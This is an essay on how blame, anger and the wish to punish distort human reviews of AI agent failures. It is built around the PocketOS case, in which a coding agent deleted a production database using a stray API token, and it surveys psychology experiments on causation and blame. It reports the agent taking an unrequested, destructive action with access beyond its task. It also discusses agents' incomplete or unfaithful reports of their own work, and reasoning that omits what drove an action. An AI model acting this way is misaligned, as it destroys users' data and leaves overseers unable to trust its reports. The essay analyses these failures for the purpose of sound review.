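# How blame and the wish to punish distort human review of AI agent failures

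## What a review of an agent failure has to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or changing files. When an agent does damage, somebody usually holds an incident review to explain the failure and prevent a repeat. Engineers use the findings to decide what to repair, and trainers use them to decide what to correct. The findings also influence who pays for the loss.

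Psychologists have long studied how people judge accidents and wrongdoing. Their research suggests that even when conclusions should rest on evidence, they also depend on the wish to punish, on details that make a harm look avoidable, and on whether the actor was a person or a machine. Most of this research examines how people judge other people. In a smaller set of experiments, people judge AI systems, and very few studies test reviewers of real agent failures.

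### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data those businesses relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider, hosted the database.

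The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on the social network X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software kept apart from customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway "volume", a block of storage. To do this it needed an API token, a digital key that authorizes one program to send commands to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete production data, which Crane says he did not know. The agent sent one command to Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it instructions),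 and the volume was deleted in nine seconds with no confirmation step.

The backups seemed to have gone with it. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up rental cars and the businesses had no record of their reservations, while Crane rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had also asked the agent why it did it. The agent listed its failings and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", which Crane presented as a written confession. His post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib (2026) reported on it for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

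Railway published its account on the Tuesday, correcting Crane's on two points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the customer had all its data back. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Crane had also written that every Railway token gives full control, but Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project. He conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that a deletion ordered through the API took effect at once, while the same deletion in Railway's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. Railway has since given the API the same delay.

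Crane and Railway both had something to lose, and neither Crane's account nor Railway's is an independent review. When the data came back, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that its reporter had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Who the parties were

Much of the early coverage confused the parties' roles. The summary of a news story by Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, identified Anthropic as Cursor's operator, and Leib described Cursor as Railway's editor. Those roles differ because each party controlled something different.

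| Role | Who held it | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which builds the model | Anthropic | The model's training and the testing before release |
| Deployer, which puts a system built on the model into service | Anysphere | Cursor's standing instructions, tools and approval steps |
| Infrastructure provider, which runs the servers | Railway | Kinds of token, the delete command, backups |
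| User, who gives the task | Crane's company | The task, the project's rules, the token left in a file |
| Agent | Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 | The sequence of commands |

Others identify different parties. *Incident 1469*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS as the deployer. It includes Railway's API among the implicated systems but does not list Railway as a party. A reader who starts from that entry would have little reason to ask what Railway should have done.

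### Five questions

A review of the deletion has to settle what happened, what caused it, what each party could have foreseen, who is at fault, and what should change. These questions need different evidence, and answering one may leave the others unanswered, but people argue about them as if they were one question.

What happened is a question of fact, but the record of it can stay wrong for a long time. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, states as fact that all backups were lost and that there was "significant data loss". Crane believed this on the Saturday, but the recovery disproved it.

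A cause is a condition without which the event would not have happened, or would have been less likely. The deletion had several causes: the agent issued the command, it had access to a token with too many permissions, and the API carried out deletions without delay. If any one of these had been absent, the data would probably not have been deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes sorting such causes into system factors (training, standing instructions and the surrounding code), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The token's excessive permissions are a contextual factor, and the agent's untested assumption that the volume belonged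 to staging is a cognitive error. In the AI Incident Database, software filled in the field for the main cause with "AI". It's hard to call that false, but it leaves out the other causes.

A review has to judge each party's foresight separately, using only what that party could have known before 24 April. Anthropic had relevant evidence. Its *System Card* (2026), the February report on testing Claude Opus 4.6, describes the model using a misplaced access token that belonged to another person, when it could have asked its user to log in. But it also reports that in over a hundred simulated coding scenarios, the model was more careful than its predecessor about destructive actions, including wiping data volumes. A careful reader in March could have predicted that the model might use a misplaced token, but it was harder to predict that it would use one to destroy a database.

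Railway had also thought about accidental deletion. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab blamed such accidents on tools rather than lack of skill and advertised the 48-hour grace period that the API lacked. Crane says he had no idea what the token could do. His post also lists earlier cases of Cursor agents destroying files against instructions, which are evidence about what Anysphere should have expected. If he knew of those cases before the deletion, they are also evidence about what he should have expected.

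Fault is where the vocabulary matters most, because everyday speech uses several words for it as though they were interchangeable:

- Blame is a judgment that a particular party is at fault for a bad event, which goes further than finding that it was a cause. A stray token can be a cause. Nobody blames a token.
- Responsibility is a duty to answer for an outcome, by explaining it, repairing it or preventing a repeat. A party can have that duty without having done anything wrong.
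- Punishment is a cost imposed on a party because others hold it at fault. It includes fines and dismissal, and also public shaming.
- Liability is a legal obligation to make good a loss, and the law sometimes imposes it without fault.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left Anthropic's share of the blame for a later piece. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" holding a fully powered token had called an old part of the API, which places the trouble on the customer's side. Many onlookers went further. The French headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, quoted the view that it was entirely Crane's fault and reported that the internet had sided against him. All of them could agree on every step that led to the failure and still disagree about blame, because they differ over how much care each party owed.

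A review also has to decide what should change. This is a separate question from who was at fault, because the party best placed to prevent a repeat may not be the one at fault. Railway's delay on API deletions protects future customers regardless of who was at fault this time. Most of Crane's demands would too, including confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the original. He also argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the systems the agent acts on. Whether that argument is right does not depend on whether Crane was careless.

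### When a verdict is distorted

A judgment can be harsh or wrong without being distorted. Someone who studies the whole case and concludes that Railway was reckless to let any full-access token run an instant delete command may well be right. Crane was wrong about the backups, but he based his conclusion on Railway's documentation and a screen that showed no backups, and that evidence supported it.

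A finding of fact is distorted when something other than evidence changes it, and a verdict on conduct is distorted when reviewers judge the same conduct differently for irrelevant reasons.

Suppose two reviewers receive identical logs of the PocketOS deletion, but one learns that Railway recovered the data and the other that it was lost for good. Their estimates of the harm should differ, but not their answers about whether PocketOS knew what the token could do, because a recovery on Sunday is no evidence of what anybody knew on Friday. The second reviewer shows hindsight bias if she finds the danger more obvious in advance than the first does, and outcome bias if she rates the same decision as worse because it ended worse.

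If a human engineer had instead sent the same command with the same token, the list of technical causes should stay much the same. The remedy may reasonably change, because a company can retrain or restrict a model in ways it cannot do with an employee, and an employee may have had training or duties that the model lacked. Whether a difference is relevant therefore depends on which question the reviewer is answering, and people sometimes disagree about it in good faith. Two reviewers who hold a small company to different standards of care will disagree about Crane even if neither reviewer's judgment is distorted.

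Distortion is rarely detectable from a single verdict. Crane wrote that he was appalled by Railway's response, and in the same post he overstated the power of its tokens. His anger may have caused the overstatement, or he may have misread a confusing product, but we can't tell which from one post. Experimenters detect distortion by holding the evidence fixed, varying one detail that should not matter, and comparing many people's answers.

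### What a reviewer of an agent can inspect

Someone reviewing a colleague's mistake works largely from memory, testimony and whatever traces the work left. An agent can leave a fuller record. Ezell and colleagues write that an investigator would want every input and output (including the user's prompts and the web pages or files the agent read), the agent's tool calls, and the reasoning text that many models write before they act. The investigator would also want the system's exact version and settings, and its change history, which can show whether a recent update introduced the fault.

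The version and settings also make it possible to rerun the task, which has no equivalent in reviews of human conduct. An investigator could put the same model back in the same staging environment with the same task and count how often it deletes the volume. She could then remove the stray token, or label the volume as production data, and count again to test a claim about what caused the deletion. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that identical inputs can yield different outputs, so she would need a rate over many runs rather than a single result.

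This material is hard to get because developers and deployers hold much of it and don't keep all of it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing for some customers under agreements with them. Public databases draw mostly on news reports, which seldom contain logs. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's later answer, but not the reasoning before the command. Technical records also leave out the human decisions around an agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, recommends that investigators examine those decisions too, as aviation investigators examine the maintenance schedules and training behind a mechanical failure.

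### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The "confession" was the most quoted part of the PocketOS story, and similar apologies have become common in such reports. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, covered an agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologised. The agent in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* blamed the loss on its "own carelessness".

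A language model writes its explanation after the event, from the text in its context. In Crane's case, that text would have included the project's rules and a question about why the model had deleted his data. A model can write a fitting apology from that text whether or not it has access to the process that produced the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* made a similar point and added that agents can write what will appease a user.

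Experiments on models give some support to this caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test in which the correct option in every worked example came first. The models followed this pattern, but when asked for their reasons, they generally gave others. In a related test, researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning, so even text written before an action can leave out what drove it. In 1977 experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

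Self-explanations still have some value. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted concepts into models' internal states and found that the models could sometimes notice and name them, though he calls the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help an observer predict how they will behave on related inputs. That is useful to a reviewer, but an explanation that predicts a model's general behaviour can still be a poor account of why it ran a particular command.

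A contrite tone does not make an explanation more reliable. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three exam answers to their writers, then explain their choices after seeing the correct matches. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. When judging the texts without added context, it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six. The study used only three texts, but it shows that a model can criticize itself fluently and still judge poorly.

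A simpler problem with routine reports is that they leave out a lot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that an agent's own summary mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. OpenAI is trying to get better reports by training a model to write a separate statement about its conduct and rewarding that statement only for honesty, as described in *How confessions can keep language models honest*. As far as Crane's post shows, his agent was only answering an upset customer.

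It is safer to check an explanation against the record piece by piece. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice from the researchers Hasan and Biswas to tie an agent's reports to its command traces, the changes in its files and the actual state of the system. Reviewers can settle some claims in the PocketOS confession this way, but not all of them. They can confirm from the prompt log that nobody asked for a deletion, and they can see from the tool calls whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The agent's statement that it "guessed" the deletion would affect staging only describes a process they can't see, so earlier reasoning text and reruns could support it but not prove it. Its claim to have violated every principle is a judgment about its conduct. The agent's answer quotes two instructions. One forbids guessing, and the tool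 calls can show whether the agent checked anything before it acted. The other prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

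## How the wish to punish changes what people find

A complete log can show which commands an agent ran, but a reviewer still has to interpret them. In the PocketOS case, the reviewer has to decide how much the stray token contributed compared with the instant delete command, and whether Crane should have known what the token could do. Psychologists disagree about how people reach such conclusions. Some think the wish to punish comes early and leads people to see more causation and intention in the actions of somebody they already want to blame. Others think people work from the facts to the blame, and change their verdict when the facts change. The evidence for both views comes from experiments in which people judged other people, not AI agents.

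### People as intuitive prosecutors

Early research on how people explain behaviour compared them to scientists looking for causes. According to a history of the field by Alicke et al., researchers later compared them to lawyers, who ask whether someone's part in a harm deserves a sanction. By 1999, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues were describing people as "intuitive prosecutors", who also look for causes but are trying to win a case.

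Tetlock argues that when people see a serious violation and think violators are getting away with it, they adopt a social-control goal, the aim of enforcing shared rules by making sure violations have consequences. This goal brings a punitive motive, the wish to see the wrongdoer punished, either because he deserves it or to deter others. People then find fault more quickly. *On Being Angry and Punitive* describes the change as a lower threshold for attributing intention, which means people need less evidence to conclude that someone acted on purpose.

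Tetlock, Visser and colleagues tested the idea in *People as Intuitive Prosecutors* (2007), with North American participants. Some learned that an offence was widespread and usually went unpunished, while others learned that it was rare and usually punished. Everyone then judged a man who had committed it. The first group judged him more harshly, on a single score that combined how much they attributed the act to his character, how outraged they were and how much they wanted to punish him.

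That background could justify a heavier penalty, because a penalty that few offenders receive may have to be severe to deter anyone. But it is no reason to think worse of this offender's character. If anything, it is a reason to infer less about the offender's character, because in Harold Kelley's 1967 attribution theory, an act that many people commit reveals less about any one of them. It therefore matters which part of the score rose. Singh and Rai (2021), in *Desiring to punish leaders*, explain that Tetlock's team merged the parts because participants' answers followed a single pattern. As a result, we can't distinguish people who changed their findings from people who only wanted a stiffer penalty.

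Singh and Rai asked 168 management students in India to judge a politician whom the media accused of financial wrongdoing. Some read that he had resigned at once, some that he had resigned after six months of pressure, and some that he had stayed in office. On separate nine-point scales, students who read that he had stayed thought it more likely that he would do the same again (7.36, against about 6.5 in the other groups) and wanted more punishment (7.19, against about 6). Singh and Rai's explanation is that a resignation counts as a punishment and satisfies people's wish to punish. But staying in office under pressure also gives people a reason to expect him to do the same again, so the students may simply have been using evidence.

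Tetlock's team called their model "fair but biased but correctible". The "fair" part has good support. In *From Wrongdoing to Imprisonment*, Singh, Simons and colleagues (2012) asked Singaporeans and Americans to judge a crime that the offender had committed either intentionally or under extenuating circumstances. The circumstances affected how much people attributed the crime to his character, which affected how much they blamed him and how long a prison sentence they recommended, roughly the order a court would want.

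Findings differ on whether worse harm changes how people see the offender. Singh and colleagues found that a worse outcome led directly to more punishment, without first changing how people saw the offender. But *The punitiveness paradox* (Tetlock, Self and Singh, 2010) found that when the consequences were worse, Americans and Singaporeans also attributed more of the act to the person, even though he had not intended those consequences. The second result is more worrying for a review, because a large loss is a reason to ask for more compensation but does not show who caused it.

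"Correctible" means that people ease off when they notice they may have been unfair, and the 2007 experiments gave this some support. *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity* (Fincher and Tetlock, 2015) found that the correction is fragile. Participants imposed harsher physical punishments on extreme offenders when they could plausibly deny seeking retribution. Subtle hints that someone might scrutinise the decision stopped this. But participants in this frame of mind did not soften on learning that the justice system sometimes convicts innocent people, and they became harsher on learning that it sometimes lets guilty people go. They seem to have corrected themselves more readily to satisfy possible observers than to be accurate.

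### Anger when an offender escapes

In an earlier experiment, the source of the anger was separate from the case being judged. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Rage and reason*, told 133 students that they were in two unrelated studies. In the first, most of them watched a film scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. Before watching, 27 were told that the man had been appropriately punished, 29 were told that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and 50 were told nothing about his fate. The other 27 saw no film.

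In the second "study", all the students judged four people who had harmed someone through negligence or recklessness. One was Bill, a parking attendant who knew that a car had a faulty parking brake but left the car at the top of a steep hill because he was hurrying to earn tips. The car rolled into an intersection and injured someone riding a motor scooter, who spent six months in a wheelchair.

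The film made the three groups who saw it about equally angry. They averaged 4.18 on an eight-point scale, against 1.56 for the students who saw no film. But anger accounted for 51% of the variation in punitiveness toward people like Bill among students who thought the attacker had escaped, and for 3% or less in the other groups. Students who thought the attacker had paid for his crime recommended more punishment when they saw more intention in the act. Among those who thought he had escaped, that link weakened once the analysis took anger into account.

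This is good evidence that anger can carry over into an unrelated case, and that a sense of justice done can stop it. Goldberg and colleagues found that punitiveness rose more steeply with anger when the attacker had escaped. They did not find that injustice made everyone harsher, though people often describe the result that way. The few students who were calm after the film tended, if anything, to be lenient when the attacker had escaped, but this tendency was not statistically significant. The key group was also small, at 29 students. And as in the 2007 study, the punitiveness score mixed findings with penalties by combining judgments of intention and recklessness with blame, damages and punishment.

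### The culpable control model

Mark Alicke, a psychologist at Ohio University, has a theory that deals directly with findings. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, starts from the idea that people blame others for harms they think those others controlled. An observer judges control by looking at three links:

- The link from mind to behaviour is whether the person chose the act freely, or whether an accident or outside pressure produced it.
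- The link from behaviour to consequence is how much the act contributed to the harm.
- The link from mind to consequence is whether the person wanted or foresaw the harm, and whether it came about as expected.

All three are reasonable questions. In Crane's case, a reviewer would ask whether anyone at PocketOS chose to leave the token where an agent could read it, how much that contributed to the deletion, and whether anyone there foresaw it.

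Alicke argues that while observers examine these links, they also react emotionally to the event and the people in it. He calls these reactions spontaneous evaluations. Evidence such as a cruel intention can trigger them, and so can things outside the evidence, such as a person's reputation, attractiveness or social group.

A negative reaction encourages blame validation, which means interpreting the evidence to support a blame judgment already formed. Observers can exaggerate how much control the person had, accept weaker evidence than usual, or search for information that supports the blame. Alicke concludes that people blame by default and often adjust too little for mitigating circumstances.

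A reaction can raise blame directly, without changing the findings, or it can first change what the observer believes about control. In the second case, a reviewer would record a wrong account of the failure, and engineers might then repair the wrong thing. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) explain in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* that the model covers cases where everyone knows the offence took place and the open question is who deserves blame. The PocketOS deletion was such a case. The model does not imply that people invent offences.

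### The speeding driver

The best-known evidence for the model is an experiment published eight years before it, in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992). In the study, 174 psychology students read a short story about John, who was driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone. Half read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine. In both versions, he hit another car at an intersection, and its driver suffered cuts, a broken collarbone and a fractured arm.

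The story also included one other contributing cause. Either oil on the road kept John from stopping as quickly as usual, a tree branch hid a stop sign from him, or the other driver ran a stop sign. Students completed a sentence naming the primary cause of the accident, and could list only one.

| Other contributing cause | Students naming John: present | Students naming John: cocaine |
|---|---|---|
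| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Branch over the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| Other driver ran a stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Total | 43 of 87 | 69 of 87 |

John drove at the same speed in both versions, yet the share of students who named him as the primary cause rose from 49% among those who read about the present to 79% among those who read about the cocaine. When the other driver had run a stop sign, most students who read about the cocaine named John, while most who read about the present named something else.

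The students' ratings differed much less than their choices. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated John's causal role at 5.70 when he was hiding the present and 6.50 when he was hiding cocaine, and his responsibility at 6.10 and 6.98. Forcing people to name one cause can turn a small difference in opinion into a large difference in answers. Incident reports with a single field for the root cause do the same.

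Alicke explained the choices with three meanings of "cause" that he took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People sometimes pick the unusual condition that made the difference this time (the "lantern"), sometimes the factor that someone could most effectively change (the "handle"), and sometimes the act that most deserves condemnation (the "stain"). Alicke's students seem to have picked the stain rather than the handle that an engineer would want when fixing a system.

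### Whether a motive is evidence

Another possible explanation is that the students treated John's motive as evidence of how he drove. He was racing home to hide cocaine, and nothing in the story rules out that he had taken some of it or was too worried to watch the road. A student who imagined a worse driver would have good reason to give John a larger causal role, even without wishing to punish him.

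Alicke's second study deals with part of this objection. He told 290 students about Robert, who meets four mishaps on the way to a concert and arrives as it is ending. The students had to assume that each mishap delayed him by the same amount of time, so all four contributed equally. Only one of the four was his fault, for instance because he took a longer route to pick up drugs. Students cited this kind of event most often to explain why he was late.

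But the question had changed too. Alicke asked for ways events could have gone differently so that Robert would have seen the concert. A sensible person would name something Robert could have done differently, such as not going for the drugs, rather than a mistake by the police. The most common answer outside the four mishaps was that he should have got up earlier. So the study rules out one innocent explanation but leaves open another, that the wording of the question led people to name Robert's own actions.

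In three experiments reported in *Moral Character, Motive, and the Psychology of Blame*, Nadler and McDonnell (2012) found that a bad motive or bad character can lead people to see the same harmful act as more causal and more intentional, as well as more blameworthy. This happened even when the information about character had nothing to do with the act. They also report research on real juries by Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans, who found that learning of a defendant's criminal record made juries significantly more likely to convict when the evidence was weak or ambiguous.

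Even so, jurors can use a defendant's criminal record without distorting their judgment. In several of the mock-jury experiments that Nadler and McDonnell review, jurors gave earlier crimes more weight when they resembled the one being tried. Jurors who think this way are predicting from past behaviour. Courts restrict evidence of earlier crimes because jurors may give it too much weight, or may decide that a bad person deserves punishment whatever he did this time.

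Whether a motive is relevant depends on the question. It is relevant to blame, because most people think it is worse to speed for a bad reason than for a good one. It can also be evidence about intention. But it is relevant to causation only if it changes what probably happened. In Alicke's experiment, the students may have believed something extra about John's driving, or they may have answered a question about cause as though it were about fault. In the second case, they need not have believed anything false about the crash, but a reader who takes "primary cause" literally will still get the wrong idea about what to fix.

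### Punishment and belief in free will

People usually think punishment is fair only if the wrongdoer could have acted otherwise. So if the wish to punish influences beliefs, it should make people more inclined to believe in free will. Clark, Luguri and colleagues reported this effect in *Free to Punish* (2014).

In the first of five studies, people expressed more belief in free will after considering an immoral act than after a neutral one. The second linked the increase to a stronger wish to punish. In the third, students who learned of what seemed to be a real case of cheating in their class believed more in free will than students who did not. The fourth found that people had a lower opinion of research against free will after reading about others' immoral behaviour. The last compared countries and found more belief in free will where crime and homicide rates were higher. That comparison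 is weak because countries differ in many other ways, but the classroom study is impressive because the students believed the cheating was real.

In *Not So Motivated After All?* (2021), Monroe and Ysidron tried three times to replicate some of these findings and found no consistent evidence that immoral acts raise people's general belief in free will. People did attribute more free will to someone who had behaved immorally than to someone who had done something neutral. But in a further experiment, acts that were unusually good or merely strange had a similar effect. Their explanation is that people expect others to follow norms, and infer that someone who departs from one chose to do so.

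Clark, Winegard and Shariff replied the same year in *Motivated Free Will Belief*, with 14 new studies and an analysis that pooled the existing ones. They found a correlation of 0.25 between the punitive conditions and how much free will people attributed to a particular person, and a correlation of 0.13 for general belief in free will. They also found the effects in eight studies where participants thought the immoral act departed from norms no more than the comparison act did. They attributed part of the failure to replicate to measurement, because the effect was close to zero when the questions about free will were mixed in with many others.

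Clark's side has the stronger case on attributions to individuals. Surprise at a broken norm probably explains some of the effect, but not all. The effect on general belief is small and depends heavily on how researchers ask. Wording is also a problem across this literature. Shaw and Blakey, writing on determinism and retribution, warn that people who call an offender "morally responsible" may not mean that he deserves to suffer and may have other aims in mind, so researchers can read more into the answers than respondents intended.

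The result about individuals is the relevant one for a review, because a reviewer has to judge from evidence whether an engineer could have done something else, which is close to judging whether she acted freely. A correlation of 0.25 means that the punitive conditions account for about 6% of the variation in those judgments. This effect is modest for one reviewer but could add up over many reviews.

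### The Path Model

Bertram Malle of Brown University, with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, puts the facts first. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) accept that people react badly to a harmful event straight away, but they don't count that reaction as blame. It prompts people to ask why the event happened, and only some answers lead to blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out the full theory, the Path Model of Blame, in which people take up questions in a fixed order:

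1. They notice that an event has violated a norm.
2. They ask whether an agent caused it. If a storm broke the window, there is nobody to blame.
3. If an agent did cause it, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. If so, they ask about the agent's reasons. Breaking a car window to free a trapped child deserves no blame, while breaking it to steal a bag does.
5. If the agent did not act intentionally, they ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event.
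6. If there was an obligation, they ask about capacity, meaning whether the agent could have foreseen and prevented the event.

Bill caused the runaway car accident by parking where he did, but he did not intend it, so his wish for tips is not the main issue. Under the model, people consider his duty as an attendant and what he could have done. He knew the brake was faulty and could have looked for a flat space, but his employer had never given him guidelines for such cars. People who weigh these details may blame him a good deal even if they aren't angry.

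Malle and his co-authors also distinguish between reaching a judgment of blame and expressing it, which is risky. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of when mental states affect moral judgments, notes that blame and punishment harm their targets and can provoke retaliation. Malle's group argues that because of such consequences, people expect one another to have evidence for blame, and that this expectation keeps the judgments fairly accurate. Consistent with the model's last step, Kupfer et al. also report that people blame much less when a harm looks uncontrollable, but don't reduce praise in the same way when a good outcome was uncontrollable.

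Guglielmo and Malle, in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017), let people choose what to find out about a negative event. People were most likely, and quickest, to ask about cause, then intention, then either reasons or preventability, even under time pressure. In *Two Paths to Blame* (2017), Monroe and Malle found that people slowed down when new information changed whether an act seemed intentional, as one would expect if they had to start a different line of questions.

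The most direct challenge to Alicke is Monroe and Malle's *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019). In six experiments, people judged how much blame someone deserved for a violation, then judged again after receiving new information about causes or mental states. If blame is the default, incriminating information should raise blame more than equally strong exonerating information lowers it. Monroe and Malle found that the two had matching effects. People changed their judgments in proportion to the strength of the new information and were not held back by their first judgments, even when they had to do a second mental task at the same time. Bias appeared only in the last experiment, when people judged members of a group they did not belong to.

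Researchers have since tested the Path Model on mock jurors in a case involving AI. That work relates to how people divide blame between several parties.

### What each kind of experiment can establish

Alicke's findings and Monroe and Malle's may both be right, because their experiments test different stages of a judgment. Alicke kept the facts constant, changed something that made a person look bad, and found that this changed which cause people named. Moral disapproval can therefore affect judgments about causation, but a single answer can't show whether people would revise it after learning more. Monroe and Malle changed the facts and measured whether people adjusted their blame to match. Their results show that people can revise blame fairly, which counts against the strong claim that people routinely give too little weight to excuses.

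But Monroe and Malle told participants the new facts, such as that a man could not have prevented a harm, so participants didn't have to decide whether they were true. A reviewer has to decide what happened, often from an incomplete log and the word of someone with money at stake. According to Alicke, a hostile observer exaggerates how much control someone had, lowers the standard of evidence or looks for damaging information, and each of these is easier when the facts are uncertain. A reviewer might therefore decide the facts unfairly and still assign blame that fairly follows from them.

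The jury research supports this, since a criminal record mattered when the evidence was weak or ambiguous. The wish to punish probably distorts judgment most when the evidence is open to interpretation, and much less once the facts are clear. Disapproval of a person does seem to change which cause people name. The evidence that anger itself changes what they believe happened is weaker, because Tetlock's and Goldberg's scores combined findings with penalties.

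### Predictions for a reviewer of an AI agent

The following analysis is inferred from research on how people judge other people. Suppose a coding agent deletes a database after finding a token that an engineer left in a file, and several reviewers receive the same logs. The two models predict much of the same behavior from the reviewers, but differ in the cases below.

| What the reviewer learns | Culpable control model | Path Model |
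|---|---|---|
| The engineer left the token there while hiding a missed deadline | She names the token as the main cause more often | The motive does not change the token's causal role unless it reveals something new about what happened |
| The log has no reasoning text from before the deletion | She fills the gap in a way that gives more control to the party she dislikes | She looks for the missing information, starting with cause and intention |
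| New evidence shows that the provider's screen hid what the token could do | Her blame of the engineer falls less than equally strong incriminating evidence would have raised it | Her blame falls by as much as that evidence would have raised it |

The last case would make the best test, because the models predict different amounts of change from the same evidence. Experimenters would need incriminating and exonerating details that independent raters had judged equally strong. They would also need some reviewers to dislike the engineer at the start, because Alicke's model predicts that a hostile first impression makes exonerating evidence count for less.

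The agent is harder to fit into either model because both assume that the wrongdoer has a mind. Under the Path Model, a reviewer who treats the deletion as intentional would next want to know the agent's reasons, which may be part of why Crane's "confession" attracted so much attention. A reviewer who treats it as unintentional would ask who was obliged and able to prevent it, and would probably arrive at the people and companies around the agent. Separate experiments have studied whether people want to punish the agent.

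The intuitive prosecutor account also predicts that reviewers who believe nobody was held accountable for the earlier Cursor cases in Crane's post may judge Anysphere more severely this time, even for parts of the failure that Railway controlled. A harsher verdict would not prove a distortion, because those cases are also evidence about what Anysphere could have foreseen. A better experiment would copy Goldberg's design and make reviewers angry about an unpunished failure at an unrelated company, which would give them no evidence about Cursor. If the angriest reviewers then found more negligence in the PocketOS logs, but reviewers who had read that the other company was punished did not, the wish to punish would be the likely reason.

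## Signs that a failure could have been prevented

Alicke's theory treats blame as largely a judgment about control, but people rarely observe control directly. They infer it from details, such as a brake that nobody pulled or a warning that nobody read. A controllability cue is a detail that makes a bad outcome look as if some party could have prevented it. Many cues are sound evidence, but others mislead. An override may exist when nobody has time to use it, and a machine can seem to have more control over its actions because of what people call it. Researchers have tested such cues in experiments about robots, driverless cars and other AI systems, where participants judged invented or staged failures rather than real ones.

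### Effort and ability

The psychologist Bernard Weiner developed an influential theory of how beliefs about control affect reactions to failure. Suppose two students fail an exam. One never opened the textbook, while the other studied hard but couldn't follow the mathematics. Both causes lie within the student, but people generally think that students choose how hard they work and don't choose how much talent they have. Under Weiner's theory, failure through lack of effort therefore draws anger and penalties, and failure through lack of ability draws less of both. Bad luck and other outside causes also earn sympathy, as Jones-Jang and Park (2023) explain in *How do people react to AI failure?*

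Believing that a person had control is only one of the beliefs that can lead to blame. *Antecedents of Blame* (Jeong and Smith, 2023) used stories that separately varied whether the cause lay in the person, whether the person could control it, whether they could foresee the harm, and whether they intended it. A single detail can affect several of these beliefs at once. For example, an unread warning bears on both foresight and control.

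Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, applied the distinction between effort and ability to robots. When a robot seemed to fail from lack of effort rather than lack of ability, people attributed more agency to it, meaning more capacity to plan and control its actions, and held it somewhat more morally responsible. But they did not show the level of emotion, or the behaviour, that people usually direct at a person who hasn't tried.

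*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that found an exception to the leniency about ability. The 2,647 participants acted as investigators of a crash in which either a taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car and injured its driver. They received five pieces of evidence, including whether the taxi driver or self-driving car could have foreseen the crash, was capable of preventing it, and tried to prevent it, and then rated blame from 0 to 100.

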